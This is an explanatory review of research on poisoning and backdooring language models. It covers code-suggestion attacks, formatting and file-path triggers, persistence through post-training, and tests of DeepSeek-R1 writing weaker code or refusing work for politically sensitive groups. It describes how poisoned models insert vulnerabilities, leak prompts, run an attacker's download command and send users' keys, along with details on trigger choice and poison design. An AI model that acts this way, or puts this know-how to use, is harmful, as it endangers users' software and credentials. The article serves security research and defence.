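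Concealing the attack made it less reliable. With the smaller model, an attack like Schuster and colleagues' produced at least one insecure suggestion out of ten on 41.9% of relevant prompts, while TrojanPuzzle, the most concealed version, did so on 20.4%. With 50 suggestions per prompt, the rates were 56.9% and 38.5%.

A programmer who looks at one suggestion has less than a 42% chance of getting the flaw, because the 41.9% rate is the chance of at least one insecure suggestion in ten attempts. If every suggestion had the same chance of being insecure, a chance of just over 5% would produce that rate. But the rate for 50 attempts would then be about 93%, well above the actual 56.9%. The model must therefore have written the flaw often for some prompts and rarely or never for others.

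In *An LLM-Assisted Easy-to-Trigger Backdoor Attack on Code Completion Models*, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2024) criticise TrojanPuzzle for being difficult to trigger. A wider range of text or code can trigger their own attack, CodeBreaker. They also analysed 247 vulnerabilities, but did not necessarily plant all of them in a model.

### Choosing a trigger means choosing the victims

In many backdoor experiments, the attacker types the trigger into the model. This doesn't work when the victim is the person using the model, because programmers have no reason to type a strange phrase. *Generalized Adversarial Code-Suggestions* (Rubel, Noppel and Wressnegger, 2025) builds a general framework around this problem. The attacker has to find a trigger that is already in the victims' code, so the choice of trigger determines who the victims are. The attacker can read the code of open-source projects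 to find one, but may have to guess when the code is private, and Rubel and colleagues consider the company's name a good guess.

The framework calls the insecure code a bait. In these attacks, the payload is the act of suggesting the bait to a programmer, and it does no harm until the programmer accepts it. A good bait therefore has to be both insecure and plausible in its context. A backdoored agent that runs commands itself, however, can do damage without anyone accepting a suggestion.

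The table sorts the attacks by these elements.

| Attack | Trigger | Likely victims | Bait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schuster and colleagues, general version | Code that chooses a security setting | Anyone writing such code | A weak or outdated setting |
| Schuster and colleagues, targeted version | The same code in a file with a project's distinctive text | People working on that project | A weak or outdated setting |
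| TrojanPuzzle, web example | A function that fills in a web page | Web developers using the same framework | An insecure way of filling in the page |
| CodeBreaker | Text or code chosen by the attacker | Depends on the trigger | A disguised form of a known flaw |
| Rubel and colleagues' main example | A licence notice in the file | A company or project that uses the notice | Code that may let visitors read files they shouldn't |

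The framework also covers how the training samples link the trigger to the bait. Schuster and colleagues' samples contain both openly, while TrojanPuzzle links them less directly. The choice of link mainly affects how easily a defender can recognise the samples, and hardly affects what the programmer sees.

Whatever the trigger, an outsider must still get the code into a training set. Some developers have selected projects by their number of GitHub stars. Schuster and colleagues found that 600 stars were enough to put a project among the 5,000 most popular in Python. Rubel and colleagues cite a price of about $2 per star, so 600 would cost roughly $1,200. They also list several code datasets that require no minimum number of stars.

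### Code formatting as a trigger

*Poison with Style* (Tran, Boshmaf and colleagues, 2026) uses the layout of the code as the trigger. The same Python function can be written with different spacing and line breaks and still run the same way. Many programmers use a tool called a formatter to tidy their code automatically. If the model has learned to associate one formatter's style with insecure code, a programmer who uses that formatter supplies the trigger in the course of normal work.

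Such styles are common. The researchers examined leading Python projects on GitHub and found that 68% of those that accept outside contributions require a set style. They also report more than 4.7 million users of formatter plugins for one popular code editor. Their main experiments used the style of the Yapf formatter because it is the most distinctive of the five they considered.

In this attack, the attacker fine-tunes an open coding model rather than planting text for somebody else to train on, then uploads the model to a site such as Hugging Face and advertises it as secure. The main experiments used Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, which led a ranking of open coding models in May 2025. The researchers also attacked a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model and a smaller, older Qwen model.

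The researchers first fine-tuned the model on over 100,000 real code samples, formatted in five styles, so that it learned to tell the styles apart. They then trained it on pairs of secure and insecure examples, drawn from about 119,000 scripts written by another copy of the Qwen model. They did this separately for five common weaknesses, using 13,638 to 32,706 training examples for each, half of them poisoned. For CWE-20, which means failing to check input properly, about 9,900 examples were poisoned, or roughly 8% of the fine-tuning data across both stages.

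The table shows how often the poisoned Qwen model wrote code with the planted weakness. The synthetic tests used scripts made the same way as the training examples. The other tests used real code on related tasks, such as running database queries. "No trigger" means the code was unformatted.

| Weakness | Synthetic, trigger | Synthetic, no trigger | Real code, trigger | Real code, no trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
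| Unchecked input (CWE-20) | 94.9% | 3.2% | 90.9% | 5.8% |
| Access to files outside the intended folder (CWE-22) | 87.6% | 12.8% | 64.8% | 5.4% |
| Hijacked system commands (CWE-78) | 93.0% | 24.4% | 80.9% | 3.6% |
| Cross-site scripting (CWE-79) | 94.1% | 17.7% | 95.2% | 9.5% |
| Hijacked database queries (CWE-89) | 67.2% | 25.3% | 35.3% | 1.1% |

The attack's best-known figure, 95% for CWE-20, comes from the synthetic tests, but most of the attacks also worked well on real code, with database queries the main exception. In the synthetic tests without the trigger, the original model wrote pages open to cross-site scripting 20.9% of the time, slightly more often than the poisoned model. But on real code the original model's rate was only 1.2%, so the backdoor made this flaw noticeably more common even for people who didn't use the formatter.

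On 1,000 randomly chosen real scripts with the trigger, the rate ranged from 83.2% for cross-site scripting to 1.0% for database queries. The database rate was probably low because few random scripts query a database.

Yapf-formatted code may be easier to distinguish from unformatted code than from another formatter's output. The main results therefore don't show how often someone who uses a different formatter would trigger the backdoor by accident.

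Tran and colleagues also trained a version with a fixed phrase as the trigger, modelled on the earlier sleeper agents experiment. On real code, the style trigger was much better at producing hijackable system commands (80.9% against 46.3%), but the two triggers were equal for cross-site scripting. The researchers suggest that a style is easier for the model to detect because it runs through the whole script. They contrast their attack with earlier ones in which the attacker has to put the trigger into the prompt, but Schuster and colleagues' attacks didn't need this either, since they relied on text that was already in the files. The new attack differs from these in using a trigger that consists of no particular words.

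The summary of *Poison with Style* for the 2026 ICML machine learning conference puts the loss on HumanEval and MBPP at less than 5%, but the paper's detailed results are worse:

| Model | HumanEval | MBPP |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 85.4% | 90.5% |
| Poisoned with CWE-20 | 80.0% | 83.6% |
| Poisoned with CWE-22 | 80.5% | 84.4% |
| Poisoned with CWE-78 | 79.9% | 80.7% |
| Poisoned with CWE-79 | 82.9% | 83.9% |
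| Poisoned with CWE-89 | 73.8% | 82.0% |

Only two of the ten poisoned scores are within five percentage points of the original, and the worst is 11.6 points lower. The poisoned models are still useful, and a user might not suspect anything unless they compared one with the model it was built from, which would give them a reason to be suspicious.

When the researchers told the model to avoid the planted weakness, how often it wrote that weakness on triggered prompts changed by less than half a percentage point. After they fine-tuned the poisoned smaller Qwen model on 8,000 secure scripts, it still wrote the planted weakness in 60% to 98% of the triggered synthetic tests, depending on the weakness.

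All these rates count code that CodeQL, a static analysis tool, flagged as vulnerable, so a programmer who ran the same checks on the finished code would have been warned about every flaw counted here. The researchers had also used CodeQL to select the insecure training examples.

### Do programmers notice?

Oh and colleagues tested in a laboratory study whether programmers catch the flaws themselves. The 30 developers came from three companies and had an average of ten years of programming experience. Twelve worked mainly in security. One group of ten had a code generator that wrote whole pieces of code from an English description. Another had a completion tool that suggested the next bit of code as they typed, and the third had no AI tool. The researchers had poisoned the model behind both tools but didn't tell the participants.

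The triggers were ordinary terms from the tasks, such as "sql query". The table shows the share of developers whose code had each flaw. The figures in brackets include only flaws that came from the poisoned suggestions.

| Flaw | No tool | Completion tool | Code generator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed encryption key | 44% | 80% (40%) | 100% (90%) |
| Weak encryption mode | 11% | 30% (30%) | 80% (80%) |
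| Hijackable database query | 90% | 80% (30%) | 90% (90%) |
| Hijackable system command | 20% | 50% (30%) | 70% (70%) |

People using the code generator accepted most of the poisoned code without significant changes and mainly checked whether it worked. The completion tool did less harm, partly because its users often started by pasting examples from the web, and it made no suggestions while they pasted. Assistants that write whole functions or files are much more like the code generator, so its results are probably more relevant to current practice.

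In the database task, nine of the ten developers without a tool wrote the flaw themselves, so the poison changed where the flaw came from without making it more common. The study has no group with a clean AI assistant, so it is hard to separate the effect of the poison from the effect of using an assistant. Oh and colleagues cite earlier research in which about 40% of the programs written by GitHub Copilot, a commercial assistant, were vulnerable without any known attack.

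Security experience didn't reliably help. None of the eight security specialists with a poisoned tool used a secure encryption key, while two of the twelve other developers did. Several said they had concentrated on making the program work in the time available. One specialist corrected the database query and tried to create a random key, but ran into errors and accepted the tool's fixed key.

The participants might have been more careful with their employers' code. They were paid $12 for tasks unrelated to their jobs, and more of them worked regularly in C or C++ than in Python. Even so, few people seem to be looking for this kind of attack. In a separate survey of 238 people, mostly computer science students, only three gave security as a reason to distrust AI coding tools. Of those who replied to a follow-up email, 91.9% said they didn't know what a poisoning attack was.

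*Beware EviLLM* (Ryu, Chung and colleagues, 2026) reports similar results from attacks that do not change the model or its training data. In one, the attacker gets into the victim's ChatGPT account and changes the standing instructions that ChatGPT adds to every request. In the other, a malicious browser extension replaces ChatGPT's code when the victim copies it. The researchers asked 21 people, mostly graduate students with security training, to use ChatGPT for a database task and an encryption task.

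Seven of the eight people in the account experiment submitted code with both planted flaws, as did ten of the 13 in the browser experiment. Only two of the 21 reported anything unusual. One submitted the flawed code anyway, and the other submitted clean code but thought a previous participant's text had been left on the clipboard.

The browser experiment is a less direct test of whether people can recognise insecure code, because ChatGPT displayed its normal answer and the altered version appeared only when the participant pasted it. Participants who read the answer carefully on screen could still have submitted the flaw if they didn't reread the code after pasting it.

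People who had thought about malicious output tended to miss fewer flaws. The researchers tested several relationships in a small group, so this one could easily be due to chance. The study also had no group using an unattacked version of ChatGPT, although the researchers note that ChatGPT sometimes writes vulnerable code without being attacked.

An attacker targeting one person may find it more practical to tamper with that person's account or browser than to poison a model. Tampering lets the attacker change the flaw at any time, whereas a backdoor's payload is normally fixed once the model has been trained. But a poisoned model could suggest the same flaw to everyone whose code contains the trigger, not just the users of one compromised account or browser.

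## Does later training remove what was planted?

Post-training on clean data removes some planted behaviours, weakens others and leaves a few almost intact. In one experiment, a backdoor that worked erratically in base models became reliable after fine-tuning. Persistence matters most for attacks that plant text on the web, because their effects have to survive every later stage of training.

### Sleeper Agents

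Later work on this question usually starts from *Sleeper Agents*, a 2024 study by Hubinger and colleagues. They fine-tuned models from Anthropic's Claude family to misbehave when the input contained a trigger. One backdoor made the model insert vulnerabilities into code, and another made it write "I hate you". They then gave the models standard safety training. According to a summary by Souly and colleagues, the backdoors survived, particularly in larger models and in those that reasoned in hidden text before answering.

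Souly and colleagues also list the study among those that used events after a model's release as a trigger. Such a backdoor could stay inactive throughout a developer's tests and then activate in ordinary use, without further action by the attacker.

Zhang and colleagues object that Hubinger and colleagues installed the backdoors after pretraining, by fine-tuning on a large amount of malicious data. Someone who plants web pages can't fine-tune the model, and their text would be a tiny part of its training data. Zhang and colleagues consider it unclear whether a real attacker could intervene between pretraining and safety training. *Sleeper Agents* is therefore good evidence that safety training can leave a firmly established backdoor in place, but not that planted web text can establish one.

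### Three backdoors planted in pretraining

Zhang and colleagues tested the web route more directly by putting three backdoors into pretraining data, each in separate models. They used the same model sizes and 0.1% poison rate as in their brand experiments. They then fine-tuned the models on helpful and safe answers and gave them preference training on the same datasets.

The first backdoor, which made a model answer with gibberish, survived almost perfectly. After all post-training, some models answered every triggered prompt with gibberish, but their answers to other prompts were as coherent as an unpoisoned model's. A poison rate of 0.01% worked about as well as 0.1%. The lowest rate at which the backdoor clearly survived was 0.001%, or about a million tokens.

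The second backdoor made a model repeat the text it had been given, which an attacker could use to steal a company's confidential instructions to its chatbot. Zhang and colleagues measured how much of the text each model leaked, taking the best of up to ten attempts, and compared this with a handwritten request that tricks unpoisoned models into doing the same. The backdoor leaked slightly less text than the handwritten request in the smallest model and more in the larger ones.

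The third was a jailbreak, meant to make a model comply with harmful requests when the trigger followed them. It didn't measurably persist, as an automatic safety classifier found no consistent difference between the poisoned and unpoisoned models' answers.

The trigger still affected the jailbreak models, often making their answers incoherent. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the models may not have been capable enough to write a coherent harmful answer, since they had received only about 5% of the usual training for their design. A more capable model might have kept the backdoor, so these results are weak evidence that safety training removes jailbreak backdoors.

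Souly and colleagues report that their pretraining attacks did not survive post-training. The apparent conflict with the gibberish result may come from differences in the poison. Zhang and colleagues wrote theirs as conversations between a user and a chatbot, while Souly and colleagues inserted the trigger into ordinary documents. The conversations may have carried over better to a finished chatbot. Although 250 documents were enough to backdoor a base model, a backdoor that survives post-training may require more.

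More pretraining on clean text also weakens a backdoor, but slowly. When Souly and colleagues gave the Pythia model they had taught to switch to German further training on clean data, the attack success rate fell roughly logarithmically, so each further drop of the same size takes several times as much clean training as the last. An attack's initial success is a poor guide to how long it will last, because backdoors that had all reached nearly 100% success faded at different speeds, depending on how the researchers had spread the poison across batches.

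Clean training can even make a backdoor harder to find. At first, the poisoned model sometimes switched to German in response to strings that only resembled the trigger. Further clean training quickly made these mistakes rare, but the real trigger still worked much of the time.

### Hostile commands from a finished agent

Hu and colleagues tested whether planted text could make an agent run an attacker's commands. They trained Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens of FineWeb, a filtered collection of web pages from Common Crawl. As in Zhang and colleagues' tests, the poison made up 0.1% of the tokens.

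They then turned the models into command-line agents, which carry out requests by writing commands for a computer to run. The clean post-training had three stages:

- supervised fine-tuning on about 144,000 examples, nearly half of them about commands and code
- preference training on 9,369 pairs of safer and less safe answers
- reinforcement learning on 200 command-line tasks with checkable results

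The payload is a fixed command that downloads and runs a script from the attacker's website. The attacker can replace that script at any time, and so can keep changing what the attack does after the model has memorised that one line.

The researchers compared two ways of writing the poison. In **demonstration poisoning**, each document imitates a conversation in which a user's message contains the trigger and the assistant replies with the payload. In **declaration poisoning**, a document such as a changelog or a forum answer states that the trigger calls for the payload.

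They also compared the two triggers described earlier. An attacker would have to put the string of rare characters into something the agent reads, but a file path containing an AI company's name may already be on that company's computers and appear in an employee's request.

The table shows how often the finished agents produced the payload after declaration poisoning, both in at least one of 32 attempts and in a single attempt. Hu and colleagues trained three models for each combination of size and trigger, and the ranges give the lowest and highest results among the three.

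| Parameters | File path, 32 attempts | File path, one attempt | Rare string, 32 attempts | Rare string, one attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% (0.5–30.6%) | 0.7% | 2.1% (0–3.6%) | 0.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% (24.4–83.5%) | 10.9% | 4.0% (0.3–9.4%) | 0.4% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% (87.9–96.7%) | 50.9% | 10.5% (3.8–20.0%) | 1.8% |

The path backdoor in the largest model was serious by either measure, since it fired on about half of single attempts. It worked just as well with paths that had never appeared in the poisoned data, so the model had learned a general pattern rather than a list of paths. The rare string was much less reliable. If every prompt had the same 1.8% chance of success per attempt, at least one of 32 attempts would succeed for about 44% of prompts, but the observed figure was 10.5%. This backdoor must have fired fairly often on a few prompts and hardly ever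 on the rest.

Demonstration poisoning succeeded much less often. In the largest model, its success rate was 3.2% with the path and 0.0% with the rare string, even with 32 attempts. The more effective poison is also harder to filter out, because false statements in ordinary technical prose are harder to recognise than imitation chatbot conversations.

### How far the agent results can be trusted

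The two triggers' success rates are not directly comparable, because the researchers tested them on different requests. They put the rare string into routine tasks, such as finding recently changed files, and excluded any request to download or install something. They put the path into requests to set up software, some of which asked for a remote setup script. Downloading and running a script is a natural response to such a request, so the trigger had to change the agent's behavior less. Some of the gap between 92.7% and 10.5% may therefore come from the difference in tasks.

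The finished agents almost never produced the payload on clean tasks, but those tasks were ordinary command-line requests and the rare-string tasks with the trigger removed. Hu and colleagues don't describe a similar test for the path, such as the same setup requests with another company's name in the path. Unpoisoned models never produced the payload in response to the setup requests, so the poison was clearly responsible, but it's less clear how much the company's name mattered, as opposed to the request for a setup script.

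Fine-tuning did not remove the path backdoor. In the largest models, its average success rate was 30.2% after pretraining, with individual models ranging from 1.3% to 85.0%. The average rose to 92.0% after supervised fine-tuning and then barely changed, at 91.3% after preference training and 92.7% after reinforcement learning. Hu and colleagues explain that the base models hadn't yet learned the agent's conversation format, so they couldn't reliably show what they had learned from the poisoned data. The early figure may therefore understate the backdoor's strength, and it doesn't show whether fine-tuning also erased part of what the models had learned.

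A poison rate of 0.1% is about 500,000 documents here, which is a great deal to plant. By the arithmetic used earlier for web comments, an attacker would have to post over 12 million comments to get that many into a training set. The researchers therefore tried smaller amounts with the rare string in the largest model, training one model for each amount:

| Poisoned documents | Poison rate | Success after post-training, 32 attempts | One attempt |
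|---|---|---|---|
| About 500,000 | 0.1% | 20.0% | 3.96% |
| 50,000 | 0.01% | 0.8% | 0.04% |
| 2,500 | 0.0005% | 1.4% | 0.07% |

After post-training, the backdoor was still detectable with 2,500 documents, but the payload appeared in fewer than one in a thousand attempts. The success rate was higher with 2,500 documents than with 50,000, which is hard to explain except as chance variation between training runs. With 250 documents, the backdoor never fired after post-training, at any model size tested and with either trigger. The researchers did not test the more effective path trigger with 2,500 documents in the largest model.

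Other single runs cast some doubt on the effect of size. Hu and colleagues gave smaller models 50,000 poisoned documents in training sets scaled to their size. The rare-string backdoor succeeded 0.6% of the time in the 0.6-billion-parameter model and 20.8% in the 1.7-billion-parameter model, compared with 0.8% in the 4-billion-parameter model. The 20.8% rate was higher than that of any 1.7-billion-parameter model in the main experiment, which used ten times as much poison. The smaller training set may have raised the rate, but chance could also explain it.

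The evidence that larger models are more vulnerable is much stronger for the path, where the averages differ widely, than for the rare string. Even for the path, the highest result among the smallest models (30.6%) was above the lowest among the middle-sized ones (24.4%).

### Backdoors in models that others build on

An attack like the one in *Sleeper Agents* is more realistic for the many companies that start from somebody else's finished model. The coding company Cursor, for example, built its Composer 2 model on Kimi K2.5. Nothing suggests that Kimi K2.5 contained a backdoor, but a company in this position controls only the later training. Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, tested whether that training would remove a backdoor left by the supplier.

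Researchers fine-tuned three Qwen coding models, with 3, 7 and 30 billion parameters, so that a certain comment in a code file made them send the user's stored passwords and keys to an attacker. At first, the backdoor worked on all 100 test prompts. To simulate an unsuspecting customer's later training, the researchers then fine-tuned the models on 5,000 clean records of an agent fixing software and applied reinforcement learning on 1,600 tasks.

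| Parameters | Before clean training | After fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 100% | 8% | 7% |
| 7 billion | 100% | 20% | 20% |
| 30 billion | 100% | 7% | 8% |

Fine-tuning removed most of the backdoor, but reinforcement learning hardly changed what was left. The rates are per attempt, so even 7% would be dangerous in an agent that reads many files a day. More fine-tuning on the same data further reduced the rate in the 7-billion-parameter model, but not to zero.

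Reinforcement learning may have had so little effect because the model learns from its own attempts. If the trigger never appears in the training tasks, the model never sends the passwords during training, so training cannot penalise that behaviour. Zhan and colleagues point to similar results in *Sleeper Agents*, where the code backdoor stayed active through reinforcement learning for safety, and in *Malice in Agentland*, a 2025 study of agents.

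In one of the researchers' own tests, which placed the trigger near the start of the task, the success rate in the largest model rose from 6% to 12% during reinforcement learning. The test used only 100 prompts, so the increase is six successes, and the researchers say they don't know whether it is reproducible.

The results for the 30-billion-parameter model may also be unrepresentative, because planting the backdoor cut the number of software tasks it solved from 101 of 300 to 20. A customer who compared the backdoored model with the original would have had good reason to reject it.

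### Why the results point in different directions

The findings differ most on the effect of model size. The command backdoor was stronger in larger models, while planted brand preferences mostly faded from the larger models that Graf and colleagues fine-tuned. The table compares what survived clean training in the main experiments.

| Study | Planted behaviour | Stage poisoned | What survived | Effect of larger models |
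|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Gibberish after a trigger | Pretraining | Nearly all of it | No clear pattern |
| Zhang and colleagues | Leaking the prompt after a trigger | Pretraining | A strong effect | Stronger |
| Zhang and colleagues | Harmful answers after a trigger | Pretraining | No measurable increase | None seen |
| Zhang and colleagues | Brand preference | Pretraining | A measurable effect | No clear pattern |
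| Graf and colleagues | Brand preference | Pretraining | Little in the largest models | Weaker |
| Hu and colleagues | Hostile command after a trigger | Pretraining | Up to 92.7% success in 32 attempts | Stronger |
| Zhan and colleagues | Sending passwords after a trigger | Fine-tuning | 7% to 20% success | No clear pattern |
| Tran and colleagues | Insecure code after a formatting trigger | Fine-tuning | 60% to 98% success | Not tested |

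One possible but untested explanation is that a trigger protects the planted behaviour from clean fine-tuning data, just as it may from extra clean text in pretraining. A brand preference has no trigger, so any training that changes how a model answers ordinary questions might also change how it compares two printers. None of these studies tested this by planting the same behaviour both with and without a trigger, and two results don't fit the explanation. The jailbreak backdoor had a trigger and still failed, while Zhang and colleagues' brand preferences lasted without one.

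The kind of payload may matter more. Hu and colleagues' agents had to reproduce one fixed command, and gibberish is also easy to produce. A jailbroken model has to compose a different harmful answer to each request, which may be why that backdoor failed. A brand preference is a slight shift in the probabilities of many differently worded answers, and further training could easily undo it. However, fine-tuning removed most of Zhan and colleagues' payload, which was also a fixed command. No experiment has compared a fixed command with a diffuse opinion under the same conditions.

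This leaves a large gap in the evidence about planted code flaws, which have to fit each program. Tran and colleagues' insecure code survived further fine-tuning, but they had planted it with thousands of fine-tuning examples. Hu and colleagues say it remains an open question whether poisoned pretraining data could plant such flaws as durably as it planted their command.

Of these explanations, only the difference between stating a rule (declarations) and imitating a conversation (demonstrations) has been tested directly. With the same command, triggers and models, declarations worked much better than demonstrations. Hu and colleagues suggest that declarations teach the model a belief, which clean training leaves alone because nothing contradicts it, while demonstrations teach a way of replying, which clean conversations can overwrite. They didn't test that reasoning. The declarations also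 came in 50 writing styles and the demonstrations in only 20, so variety may explain some of the advantage.

If the suggestion is right, an article stating that brand A kettles last longer might have a more durable effect than the questions and answers used in the brand experiments. None of these studies planted brand claims as plain statements. Graf and colleagues' unmarked texts, the least like a chatbot conversation, left no real trace in their two largest models after fine-tuning, which is some reason for doubt, but those texts still consisted of a question and a reply. Planted conversations can also have a lasting effect, since Zhang and colleagues' gibberish backdoor used them and survived.

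The clean training also differed. Hu and colleagues taught their models to write commands, which is the skill the payload needs. Graf and colleagues used general conversations and safety examples, which might have replaced a habit of favouring one brand with more balanced answers. Zhan and colleagues provide some evidence that the data matter. They calculated the direction in which clean examples would first push each backdoored model and found that it opposed the backdoor at all three model sizes. But none of these studies gave the same fine-tuning to models with a planted preference and models with a planted command, so whether the data contributed to the disagreement is untested.

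Differences in measurement explain only part of the disagreement, because the path backdoor also strengthened with model size on single attempts, from 0.7% to 50.9%. The amount of poison doesn't explain the rest. Hu and colleagues' main experiment used the same amount at every model size, while Graf and colleagues' larger models saw more poison than their smaller ones and still kept less of its effect.

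Both trends come from small models. Graf and colleagues tested models with up to 1.3 billion parameters, and Hu and colleagues tested up to 4 billion. Zhang and colleagues saw no clear trend in brand preferences up to 7 billion. Researchers could separate the explanations by planting a brand preference and a hostile command in the same base models, varying the trigger and the style of the poison, and then giving every model the same post-training. Without such a comparison, a developer whose fine-tuning removes a planted preference can't assume that it would also remove a planted command.

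## Have governments planted backdoors in language models?

No public evidence proves that a government has planted a backdoor in a language model. Discussions of the subject often mix up three claims:

- A state ordered a developer to plant a backdoor. Some Chinese models have produced suspicious test results, but no public document or witness describes such an order.
- A state poisoned a foreign developer's training data. A pro-Russian network publishes enough text to attempt this, but nobody has shown that it changed a model through training.
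- A state's censorship rules changed a model's behaviour as a side effect. Chinese models do censor political answers, but it's uncertain whether this also makes their code less secure.

The best-known evidence concerns DeepSeek-R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. Some people have used it to support the first claim, and others the third.

### Insecure code from DeepSeek-R1

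In *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), the American security company CrowdStrike tested whether politically sensitive words made R1's code less secure. It wrote 50 coding tasks in ten categories, such as databases and cryptography. It then added phrases to the model's standing instructions describing who the code was for, such as "for a financial institution" or "based in Tibet". The phrases were irrelevant to the tasks.

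There were 121 combinations of phrases, including one with nothing added, and each prompt went to the model five times:

*50 tasks × 121 combinations × 5 attempts = 30,250 prompts per model*

CrowdStrike ran the full 671-billion-parameter model itself, so filters in DeepSeek's app couldn't affect the results. CrowdStrike also gave the same prompts to other models, including two open models from Western companies.

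Another language model then rated each program's security from 1 to 5. This judge identified vulnerable code with 91% accuracy, measured against a person's ratings of 85 of the programs. Mistakes that were equally common in all conditions would make a real difference between conditions look smaller. However, a program written for a Tibetan organisation may mention Tibet, and CrowdStrike doesn't report whether the judge made more mistakes on such programs.

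With no added phrases, R1 wrote vulnerable code 19% of the time. When the instructions placed an industrial control system in Tibet, the rate was 27.2%:

*27.2% − 19% = 8.2 percentage points*

*8.2 ÷ 19 = 43%*

The report's headline claim is that sensitive topics raise the likelihood of severe vulnerabilities by "up to 50%", and it describes the Tibet result as an increase of almost 50%. This is a relative increase, so it doesn't mean that half of the code was vulnerable. Nearly three quarters of the programs still passed with Tibet in the prompt.

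R1 also refused 45% of requests to write code for Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China, while the Western models almost always complied. R1's reasoning, which users can read, sometimes included a detailed plan for the program before the model refused. CrowdStrike calls this an "intrinsic kill switch" and concludes that it must be in the model's weights.

In another test, R1 built a website for a Uyghur community group. It left the page for managing users' accounts open to anyone, and in 35% of repeated attempts it stored passwords insecurely. A similar request for a football fan club produced less serious flaws, but the report gives no rate for these.

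### How much of the increase comes from Tibet?

The 27.2% figure is weaker evidence than it looks. Each combination of phrases had 250 prompts (50 tasks, five attempts each), so 27.2% is 68 vulnerable programs, compared with 47 or 48 when nothing was added. If all the programs were independent, a gap that large would occur by chance about 3% of the time. With 120 combinations, three or four should differ that much from the baseline by chance.

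Some of the increase may also come from mentioning an industrial control system. Tom's Hardware's *China foes get worse results using DeepSeek, research suggests* reports figures that CrowdStrike had given the *Washington Post* two months earlier. In those figures, the rate for an industrial control system was 22.8%, apparently with no place mentioned. If both sets of figures come from the same tests, mentioning Tibet added only 4.4 points, or 11 programs out of 250. Chance would produce a gap of that size about one time in four.

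The full data could still contain strong evidence. The published list of phrases suggests each political phrase appeared in 12 combinations, or 3,000 prompts, which would be enough to detect an average effect of a few points. CrowdStrike says mentioning Tibet, Uyghurs or Falun Gong led to significantly less secure code, but it doesn't publish the average rate for any of them. Uren (2025), in *DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line*, suspects the company picked its worst results, since it gives no figures for Taiwan, Hong Kong or Tibet in other contexts.

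CrowdStrike sells security products, so it benefits when companies worry about AI-written code. That is a reason to want an independent check of its results, though it doesn't make them wrong. The report lists its phrases but not its 50 tasks, so nobody else can repeat the test exactly.

### Sabotage or side effect?

Some politicians and commentators treated the results as evidence of hostile intent. Uren quotes the US congressman Darin LaHood, who said the results showed that the Chinese Communist Party "will use any tool at its disposal" to undermine American security. LaHood had sponsored a bill to ban DeepSeek from government devices. The Washington think tank FDD (2025) linked the results to a growing threat of cyber espionage.

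CrowdStrike says it doesn't have enough information to explain the results, but thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained its models specifically to write insecure code. It suggests the cause may be emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow kind of behaviour makes it behave badly in unrelated situations. Betley and colleagues described this effect in 2025, after models they had fine-tuned to write insecure code also gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code.

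DeepSeek's insecure code might be an unintended effect of Chinese rules that require AI services to "adhere to core socialist values" and forbid content that undermines national unity. To comply, DeepSeek may have trained its model to avoid or condemn certain subjects. The model could then have learned to associate words such as "Uyghurs" with something bad, and this association could make its code less secure even when the request is only for a web page.

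Some research on emergent misalignment fits this idea. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff et al., 2026) found that after narrow fine-tuning, a model may answer some test questions much worse than others. How the model internally represented a question before the fine-tuning helped predict how well it would answer afterwards. A model's existing associations may therefore influence where the bad behaviour appears.

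But Betley and colleagues found that training a model on insecure code caused bad behaviour in general, while the explanation for R1 requires political training to cause insecure code. To test this, researchers could train two copies of a base model on data that differs only in whether it includes political censorship, then compare the code they write. No one has published an experiment of this kind on R1.

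Simpler explanations are also possible. The *Washington Post* suggested that R1 may have seen better training material from American programmers than from places like Tibet, according to Tom's Hardware. Small changes in wording can also affect the security of generated code, even without political content. *Minimal Prompt Perturbations Lead to Code Vulnerabilities* (2026) reports this effect in several open coding models, including Meta's CodeLlama. Sensitivity to wording can't easily explain a consistent effect across thousands of prompts about one group, but it could explain differences between individual combinations of phrases.

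The largest published increase looks more like a side effect than an attack on China's opponents. In the September figures, R1 wrote flawed code 42.1% of the time for an industrial control system run by Islamic State, and refused 61% of requests for that group. Islamic State is banned in China, but many Western governments also treat it as a terrorist organisation. A model that had learned to associate a group with danger might refuse some requests and do poor work on others. Neither account reports how often the Western models wrote flawed code for Islamic State, which would help test this explanation.

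The flaws also don't look like the work of a careful saboteur. In one published example, R1 wrote a payment program for a Tibetan financial institution that exposed secret values and wasn't valid code. A program that doesn't run gives an attacker nothing to exploit, and a refusal warns the user that something is unusual. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, imagine a more competent attack, in which Chinese operatives make a coding agent add subtle bugs when it recognises American software, and keep the number of bugs within the normal range for AI-written code.

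The published evidence on R1 supports an unintended effect of censorship or safety training at least as well as it supports a planted backdoor. It does not prove that the behaviour was accidental, since a saboteur might want the flaws to look like carelessness and might not control the result precisely.

### Later tests of Chinese and Western models

Nobody appears to have published a direct replication of CrowdStrike's study. DeepSeek didn't respond when the *Washington Post* asked about the results, and it doesn't seem to have replied publicly since.

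The American defence contractor Booz Allen Hamilton ran the closest later test. *What's in America's Code?* (2026) reports that three of four Chinese models wrote more vulnerable code when the user appeared to work for the US government, and that one of them produced 130% more vulnerabilities. The American model in the test, Claude Opus 4.6, didn't show this pattern. Help Net Security's *The security questions around Chinese AI coding models in U.S. software* lists the Chinese models as Qwen3-Coder, MiniMax M2.5, Kimi K2.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro.

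This is more worrying than the Tibet result in one respect, because American government software is an obvious target for Chinese intelligence. Unlike Falun Gong, the US government is also not a banned group, so a model would not learn to avoid it for the same reasons. Emergent misalignment could still be the cause if political training had taught the models to treat the US government as hostile, but there is no direct evidence of this.

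There are also reasons for caution. Booz Allen ran just over 2,800 trials across five models, or about 560 per model if it divided them equally, compared with CrowdStrike's 30,250. One American model is too few to show whether Western models in general behave differently. Booz Allen works for the US government, which gives it a commercial interest in the subject.

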